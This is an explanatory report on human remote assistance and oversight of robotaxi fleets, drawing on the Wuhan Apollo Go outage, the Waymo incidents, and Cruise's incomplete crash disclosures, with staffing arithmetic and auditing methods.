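Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, failed at several of these steps one evening when more than 100 of its cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger whose car stopped just after a corner. He read on the screen that he should stay inside with his belt on and that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered in less than 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, said that staff were on their way, and offered him a refund and the option of getting out. The door opened normally and he left. The service was reasonable, except that staff did not arrive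 within the promised five minutes.

A passenger named Lu was stranded on an elevated road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. He told reporters that the SOS button was useless and that his calls from the rear screen kept cutting off, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*. Some time after ten, when he had been stuck for nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he didn't dare get out because he didn't know where to walk. The police and an Apollo Go driver reached him after eleven. Another passenger, Zhou, said her car kept warning her about a fault and telling her not to open the door, yet drove on for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her off the road, and she still had to pay the fare.

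The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* describes a video in which a traffic officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid of the traffic and called the police. Being able to open the doors is little help to passengers who can't get out safely. Police said nobody was injured, which was partly luck, as Carscoops (2026) reports several collisions.

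One passenger got through in seconds, but 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another had to ring the service line more than 20 times. The reason isn't clear, though a shortage of agents would explain much of the difference. If 100 passengers call ten agents at once and each call takes six minutes, the last caller waits 54 minutes. If agents spend only one minute on each first call, asking whether anyone is hurt and whether traffic is passing on both sides, the last caller waits nine minutes. The agents can then ring back the people in the most dangerous places first. The company can also play a recorded message in every affected car.

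### An unpublished cause

The only official cause given so far is the "system failure" in the police's preliminary statement. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily found no explanation from the company in September.

There are two unofficial explanations. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot, and puts the number of cars at about 200. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents the same claim as a preliminary finding of the investigation. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), instead says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response. This fits what the agents told passengers, but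 agents under pressure may have repeated the most plausible excuse.

If engineers stopped the fleet, a company needs a second person to approve any command to many cars, a limit on how many cars one command can reach, and software that delays a non-urgent stop until the car is out of traffic. If the connection failed, the cars needed a way to reach the shoulder without it. Other companies have good reason to adopt both sets of protections without waiting to learn which explanation is correct.

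Chinese regulators acted before publishing a cause for the outage. CGTN (2026) reported that on 14 April three ministries called for a nationwide self-inspection and correction campaign, with closer safety supervision and better emergency response. The government also stopped issuing new licences, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could keep running existing services but could not add cars, start new tests or expand to another city. Baidu's Wuhan service remained suspended during the investigation. The industry review ended in late June, and cities gradually resumed issuing permits. By early August, passengers could call Apollo Go cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

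The most lasting change may be a mandatory national standard, whose drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the standard requires the ADS to control the vehicle sensibly with onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Brettin and colleagues argue for something similar. None of the reported measures sets a time limit for answering a stranded passenger, though the ministries' call for better emergency response could cover this. California's 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not passengers.

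### The San Francisco blackout

The Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025 had a different problem, a backlog of requests to human operators about junctions where the traffic signals were dark. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the delays came largely from sending these requests as a precaution. A request delays one car by a few seconds on a normal day, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, the wait can leave a street blocked.

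According to the Los Angeles Times, people had to move more than 60 robotaxis, some of which were in the way of first responders. That is about 6% to 8% of the fleet of 800 to 1,000 that Fortune (2026) describes as blocking roads and impeding emergency vehicles, so Fortune probably overstates how many were stuck at any one time. Moving 60 cars would still take ten crews four hours if each crew needed 40 minutes per car, including the drive through jammed streets.

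Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and improve its emergency-response procedures. Both changes address the right problem, but Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received that day or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes would be enough in another blackout.

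### How many assistants a surge needs

An operating company can estimate its own risk by calculating how many assistants are busy on average. This is the number of cars, times the requests each car sends per hour, times the seconds each request takes, divided by 3,600. The request rates below are assumptions, but the fleet of 3,000 cars and the 70 assistants on duty are Waymo's figures from February 2026.

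On an ordinary day, suppose each car sends one request an hour and each takes 30 seconds:

3,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25 assistants

Now suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, which each send six requests an hour that take 60 seconds, while the other 2,000 carry on as usual:

1,000 × 6 × 60 ÷ 3,600 = 100 assistants  
2,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 17 assistants

The total is about 117, which is 47 more than the number on duty. A company that looked only at an ordinary day would think it had nearly three times the staff it needed.

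The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no further requests. If the 70 assistants answer the 2,000 unaffected cars first, about 53 are left for the blackout, and they can close 53 requests a minute. Each of the 1,000 affected cars then gets an answer about every 19 minutes. It drives for nine of those minutes, spends one being helped, and waits for nearly nine. A 40% staff shortage therefore leaves about 470 of the affected cars standing in the queue at any moment, many of them at junctions.

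| Remedy | Assistants needed | Result with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | About 470 cars waiting at any moment |
| Reserve staff | 117 | No lasting queue once 47 more people are at work |
| Occupied cars first, if half the 1,000 have passengers | 67, leaving out the empty cars | Occupied cars wait briefly; 500 empty ones hardly move |
| Two requests an hour instead of six | 50 | No lasting queue |

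Reserve staff can handle many kinds of surge, but keeping 47 more assistants on duty around the clock would take about 7,900 hours of work a week. Having them on call at home is cheaper but slower, and streets can jam within minutes. Trainers and supervisors with current certificates for that type of request are a better reserve than rider-support agents, who already work for the service but will be taking their own calls at the same time.

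Helping occupied cars first gets their passengers moving at no extra cost, but it leaves 500 empty cars blocking the road. An empty car delays an ambulance as much as an occupied one. A better order is to help passengers in dangerous places first, then any car blocking an emergency route, then the remaining occupied cars. The company can also shorten the queue by telling empty cars to park before they reach a dark junction.

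Reducing the number of requests helps most. In this example, the 70 assistants can handle up to 3.2 requests an hour from each affected car. The developer can get below that by letting the ADS treat a dark junction as an all-way stop, or by having an assistant confirm a power cut once for a whole district. However, a single mistake in a district-wide confirmation affects hundreds of cars, some of which may treat a working red light as if it were out. Each car should therefore use the confirmation only where its own cameras detect no lit lamp, and send a request if they detect one.

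A sensible company would first reduce the number of requests for help, then decide which to answer first and keep enough reserve staff for those that remain. It should then practise handling surges, because requests also arrive in bunches and demand in the busiest minutes is well above the average. These steps don't help if the connection fails, as may have happened in Wuhan. Passengers then depend on what the car can do on its own and how soon a crew can reach them.

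### Passengers who do not respond

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles. A Waymo employee tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

Emergency crews in Austin call such passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days, according to the Los Angeles Times. About 3% of the calls, or roughly three, led to a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not give reporters a number. We would need the number of rides in each city to tell where passengers are more likely to trigger a call.

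Staff usually speak to the passenger over the speakers, look through the cabin camera, and call 911 if the passenger still doesn't respond. It is hard to decide how long to wait before calling. Waiting nearly an hour does no harm if the passenger is asleep, but brain damage can begin within about five minutes if their heart has stopped. Calling immediately whenever a passenger's eyes are closed would send even more ambulances to people who don't need them, and those crews may be needed elsewhere.

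The answer should depend on what the agent can see and hear:

- If the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, or sees that they aren't, the agent calls 911 immediately.
- If the passenger is breathing but doesn't react, the agent turns up the speakers and the cabin lights and rings the passenger's phone, then calls 911 after two minutes.
- If the passenger stirs or mumbles but won't get out, the agent keeps watching and sends a field employee, and calls 911 if the passenger gets worse.

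The two-minute limit is a judgement that doctors and the local emergency service should review. A passenger who is breathing may still need emergency help, since someone who has taken an overdose may breathe for some time before stopping. The agent should tell the dispatcher exactly what the camera shows. If the agent could see the passenger's chest rising in the dark, Austin's dispatchers might not have to assume a heart attack.

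Sending a field employee costs the company money, while calling 911 costs it almost nothing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the newspaper that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes responsibility. One call every three days would not keep a crew in Austin busy, but a company could send the crews that already collect stuck cars. A city could encourage this by charging for calls in which the company skipped its own checks. It should not charge for every call that turns out to be unnecessary, or agents will hesitate when a passenger has stopped breathing.

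Passengers can also have an emergency while awake. Waymo passengers can call 911 or reach the company's staff through the tablet in the car, and Zoox passengers can press an emergency button above them, on the screen or in the app. A woman who gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025 apparently did not have to ask for help. The car had detected "unusual activity", and an employee called to check on her and contacted 911. Such detection is a useful backup for passengers who are unable to ask for help.

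Firefighters who reach a car still need to know how to open it, keep it from moving and contact the company. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, wants all companies to use the same procedure, because a crew with four minutes to reach a call has no time to look up each model. Until the companies agree on one, the agent can help by unlocking the doors before the crew arrives, keeping the car stationary, and telling the dispatcher which door is nearest the passenger.

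### A child hit in Santa Monica

The person who needs help may also be outside the car. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braking when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately.

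A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb just north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

It was right to keep the car still and call for help before clearing the lane. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the car moved while the injured woman was still under it. In Santa Monica, the girl had already walked away from the car, but she could have been lying in front of a wheel, or a friend could have run into the road to help her. Before directing a car to move, an assistant should therefore check every camera that shows the ground around it and, if the car has an outside speaker, ask anyone nearby to confirm that the ground is clear. The NTSB's account does not cover how the assistant checked, how much time passed between the 911 call and the move,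 or whether anyone from Waymo spoke to the girl.

The assistant also did more than advise the vehicle. Calling an ambulance for a child takes different skills from judging whether a lorry is parked, so a company that expects assistants to do both has to train them for both. If a passenger had been on board, doing the job properly would have taken two people, one to ask the passenger about injuries and keep them from stepping out into traffic, and another to talk to the 911 dispatcher and watch the cameras.

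## Recording and auditing the human part of the service

After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo could not show how its assistant checked the ground before moving the car unless it had recorded the assistant's screen. An operating company needs such records to judge its staff fairly, find out what misled them, and answer investigators.

### What one record must hold

A reviewer who wasn't on duty should be able to reconstruct the whole intervention. In this invented example, a robotaxi has stopped behind a lorry and a passenger has pressed the help button.

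| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question from the ADS | 14:02:10.0, "Is this lorry parked?" |
| What the assistant saw, and when | Front camera and map; last frame captured at 14:02:15.6 and displayed at 14:02:15.8 |
| Answer | 14:02:16.1, "Parked", assistant 214 |
| What the ADS did with it | Accepted it at 14:02:16.3 and pulled out at 14:02:18.0 |
| What the agent told the passenger | 14:02:20, "The lorry is parked, and the car is going round it"; source: the assistant's note |
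| Whether it proved true | Reviewed the next day: the lorry was queuing, so both the answer and the agent's statement were false |

The company should keep the video as the remote assistant saw it, with the same compression and delay. A reviewer who watches sharper video from the car may notice brake lights that the assistant couldn't see, and blame the assistant for missing them. May Mobility deletes the raw data it streams to its agents after each session but records their screens throughout the shift, which preserves what they saw. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote-assistance software and links the session to that person's user ID. All seven companies told the senator that they log remote assistance, but none mentioned keeping a record of what staff tell passengers.

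All the times must come from synchronised clocks. If the car's clock ran half a second slow in the example, the record would show the ADS accepting the answer before the assistant gave it. The company should also record requests that nobody answered, requests the ADS resolved by itself, and stop commands that had no effect. Staff should add corrections below the original entry without changing it.

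### Privacy and retention

These recordings can show passengers asleep, ill or arguing with their families. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the companies about their retention and access policies, and the replies describe some sensible limits. Zoox says its remote staff have no access to riders' personal information, and Tesla says vehicle data stay inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. But no company said how many days it keeps any of this data.

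The invented Californian service could delete cabin video and sound after 30 days and outside video after 90, and keep the written record for three years. Injured people in California generally have two years to sue, so the written record would still exist when most claims are filed. Any crash, hard stop, complaint or emergency call should automatically suspend deletion for that trip, because pain or a dispute may arise only after the video would otherwise have been deleted. These periods are a judgement, and a company should check them against local law.

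An auditor checking what agents said must draw the sample within the first 30 days. Auditors rarely need the passenger's name, so the company can store it separately under a trip number. The company should also log which files each employee opens, to deter employees from looking out of curiosity and to establish later who knew what.

### Five measures for an auditor

Each of the following measures is useful, but each can improve while the service gets worse.

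| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | All requests, with a separate count of those the car waited for | Falls when the ADS becomes overconfident |
| Time to answer | From the moment the ADS sends the request | An average hides the longest waits, and staff under pressure may guess |
| Wrong answers by type | Random sample, checked against other evidence | A reviewer may repeat the assistant's mistake |
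| Advice the ADS rejects | Rejections as a share of answers delivered | A low share can mean good advice or an ADS that accepts anything |
| False statements to passengers | Random sample of calls, checked against the record | Agents who say nothing get a perfect score |

The number of requests a company reports depends heavily on what it counts. The senator's office cites a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the ADS about 30 times a day, but Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The office could not explain the difference. The operator and Waymo may have defined disengagement differently, and without a shared definition nobody can tell whether either figure was wrong.

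Even with a fixed definition, the count leaves out the dangerous cases in which the ADS should have requested help but didn't. The auditor therefore also has to search recordings of ordinary driving for missed requests.

An auditor can learn more about answer times from the slowest 5% of requests and the longest single wait than from the average. If 95 requests take five seconds and five take ten minutes, the average is about 35 seconds, although no request took close to that long. Unanswered requests must stay in the figures, or a failure of the control centre could make answer times look better.

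To interpret the rate at which the ADS rejects live advice, the company can compare it with the rate at which the ADS rejects deliberately wrong advice in simulation, as suggested earlier. A 2% rejection rate for live advice is reassuring if the ADS rejects 95% of the wrong advice, but if it rejects only 2% of that too, it is hardly checking the advice at all.

Complaints are a poor way to find false statements, because passengers who hear a plausible reason seldom learn that it was wrong. The reviewer should compare what the agent said with the cause of the vehicle's behaviour, as the test for a faithful explanation requires. The auditor should also report how often agents said "I don't know", since a sudden fall may mean they have started guessing.

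### How many answers to review

The arithmetic behind the 300-scene test for recruits also applies when an auditor reviews a random sample of real answers. If the true error rate is *p*, setting the chance of a clean sample of *n* answers at 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an auditor checks 300 answers and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers without a mistake. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 100 hours, which a large company can easily afford.

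One mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. An auditor who needs to show a rate below 1% then has to extend the sample to about 475 answers and find no more mistakes. The rule for extending it should be in writing before the review begins. Otherwise a company could keep discarding samples and drawing new ones until it gets one without mistakes. Good teams will sometimes need the extension too, because a team that gets only 1 answer in 1,000 wrong has about a 26% chance of at least one mistake in 300.

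The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they miss half, a clean sample of 300 supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 2%. An auditor can measure the share of mistakes reviewers miss by hiding some known wrong answers in the sample.

It also assumes that every answer matters equally. If only three of the 300 answers concern school buses, getting all three right is compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for those requests. The company should therefore sample each dangerous type of request separately, and review every answer for any type that comes up only a few hundred times a year.

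### Situations too rare to sample

Some situations produce no records to review. Waymo's letter says that its tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road had never been used outside training, so no sample of live work could show whether staff would use it well. Sampling also could not show how staff would handle a person trapped under a car, or a fire with a passenger who can't get out.

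The company has to stage these situations, for example by putting a dummy under a car on a closed track or having an actor lie still on the back seat, and then follow the whole response. The auditor records how long the assistant took to notice, whether the car stayed still, what the agent said to the passenger, and which facts reached the person who would report to the authorities. A mid-morning drill with the best team on duty tests very little, so the tests should include night shifts and bad connections.

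Staged tests have limits too. Thirty drills without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%, and staff who suspect a drill pay closer attention than usual. Drills are most useful for finding faults that would recur in every real case, such as a camera that doesn't show the area under the car, because one failed drill is enough to reveal them.

### The refusal to publish intervention rates

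Outsiders can't calculate even the first of the five measures. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, and what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to say how often assistants intervene, according to his office and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

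Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. It also said the raw number of requests was immaterial because its cars resolve most of them before anyone replies. May Mobility said that its figures change quickly and that companies count differently, so publishing them could mislead. Tesla cited trade secrets as its reason for leaving some questions unanswered, and Nuro said that disclosing details of its technology and operations could create security and privacy risks.

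The security argument is a good reason to keep fallback procedures and access controls secret, but a yearly total of requests would hardly help an attacker. May Mobility's objection is an argument for a common definition. Waymo is right that a raw count misleads, but it could solve that by also publishing the number of requests for which its cars waited for an answer. The competitive argument is stronger, since a rival could learn from a falling rate which problems a company had solved. But Motional voluntarily disclosed the falling share of its remote interactions that involve obstacles, so at least one company thought it could safely reveal something similar.

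The case for disclosure is that companies sell these vehicles to cities and passengers as driverless, and the public can't judge that claim without knowing how much human operators help. Futurism reported that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep the figures private because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right, but a company with excellent figures might also want to hide them from rivals.

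As a reasonable compromise, regulators could receive full figures in confidence, and the public could get yearly totals by type of request after a six-month delay. An outside audit can't replace those totals unless its results are published. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. This is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but the letter doesn't include an error rate from the audit.

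Federal reporting rules cover crashes and don't require companies to count requests for help. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that cause injury or property damage if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The current version, the third amendment, took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and lets them report many minor ones monthly. The wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin would not by itself require a report, because the car hit nothing.

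Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask NHTSA to keep their crash narratives confidential. Zoox also has reporting duties under a special federal exemption for its vehicles. A few states require some information about remote assistance. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said his planned bill would include "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

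### What Cruise knew and what it reported

A company with good recordings can still give regulators a false picture if its staff leave out the most important fact. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

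The fullest account of the next three weeks is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, were the firm's clients. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

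Some people knew part of what had happened that night. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. According to notes Cruise made about ten days later, one remote assistant in Arizona said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two assistants only after Cruise had cut its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

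Cruise called up to 200 employees into a virtual "war room", where they soon focused on news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but nobody was notified until 6:28 am. At 3:45 am, an engineer worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and shared this in a channel with 77 members. Senior managers were discussing it by the end of a 6 am meeting. More than 100 employees knew about the movement before Cruise briefed its regulators that day.

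| Audience | What Cruise gave them | What happened to the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 3 October | A shortened video, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | Cruise left it out, even after its managers knew |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | The full video, over a faulty connection | Nobody mentioned it; NHTSA received the video file at 1:40 pm |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles, 11:30 am | Probably the full video, also with faults | Nobody mentioned it; the department says the video ended at the first stop |
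| NHTSA, written reports on 3 and 10 October | A description of the collision | Cruise left it out until its third report, on 3 November |

In the meetings, Cruise's staff planned to let "the video speak for itself" and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting, according to at least two people present, the presenter paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it, so the regulators did not see the dragging and could not ask about it. Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without technical problems.

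The written reports went wrong differently. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first one. Cruise's deputy general counsel had to approve it, and according to notes from that morning, she called the car's movement the "biggest issue". Nobody discussed adding it to the report. Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, and in particular how the woman was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates.

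Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In its announcement, Cruise applied that finding to the oral briefings of 3 October. Quinn Emanuel's report also contains second-hand accounts of employees being relieved that the Department of Motor Vehicles had not noticed the dragging.

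The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating by January 2024, IoT World Today reported. That year the Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, so carelessness alone can't explain the written reports.

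Better intervention records would have settled two disputes. According to notes from 3 October, a Cruise engineer attributed the pullover to remote assistance's classification of the crash as minor. Two weeks later, Cruise told the Department of Motor Vehicles that the car had moved on its own and that the assistant's input came after the final stop. A time-stamped record of that input would show which account was right. Cruise's incident database logged who had opened it but not which photographs they viewed, so the lawyers could not establish who had seen the blood trail.

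Cruise's staff did not tell NHTSA about the dragging even though the company had it on video, so recording an incident is not enough. As soon as the recording is available, an incident responder should use it to write down who was hurt, whether the car moved after the impact, and what staff did. Everyone who briefs a regulator should state each of those facts aloud and send the recording before the meeting. The person who signs the written report should first watch the whole recording.
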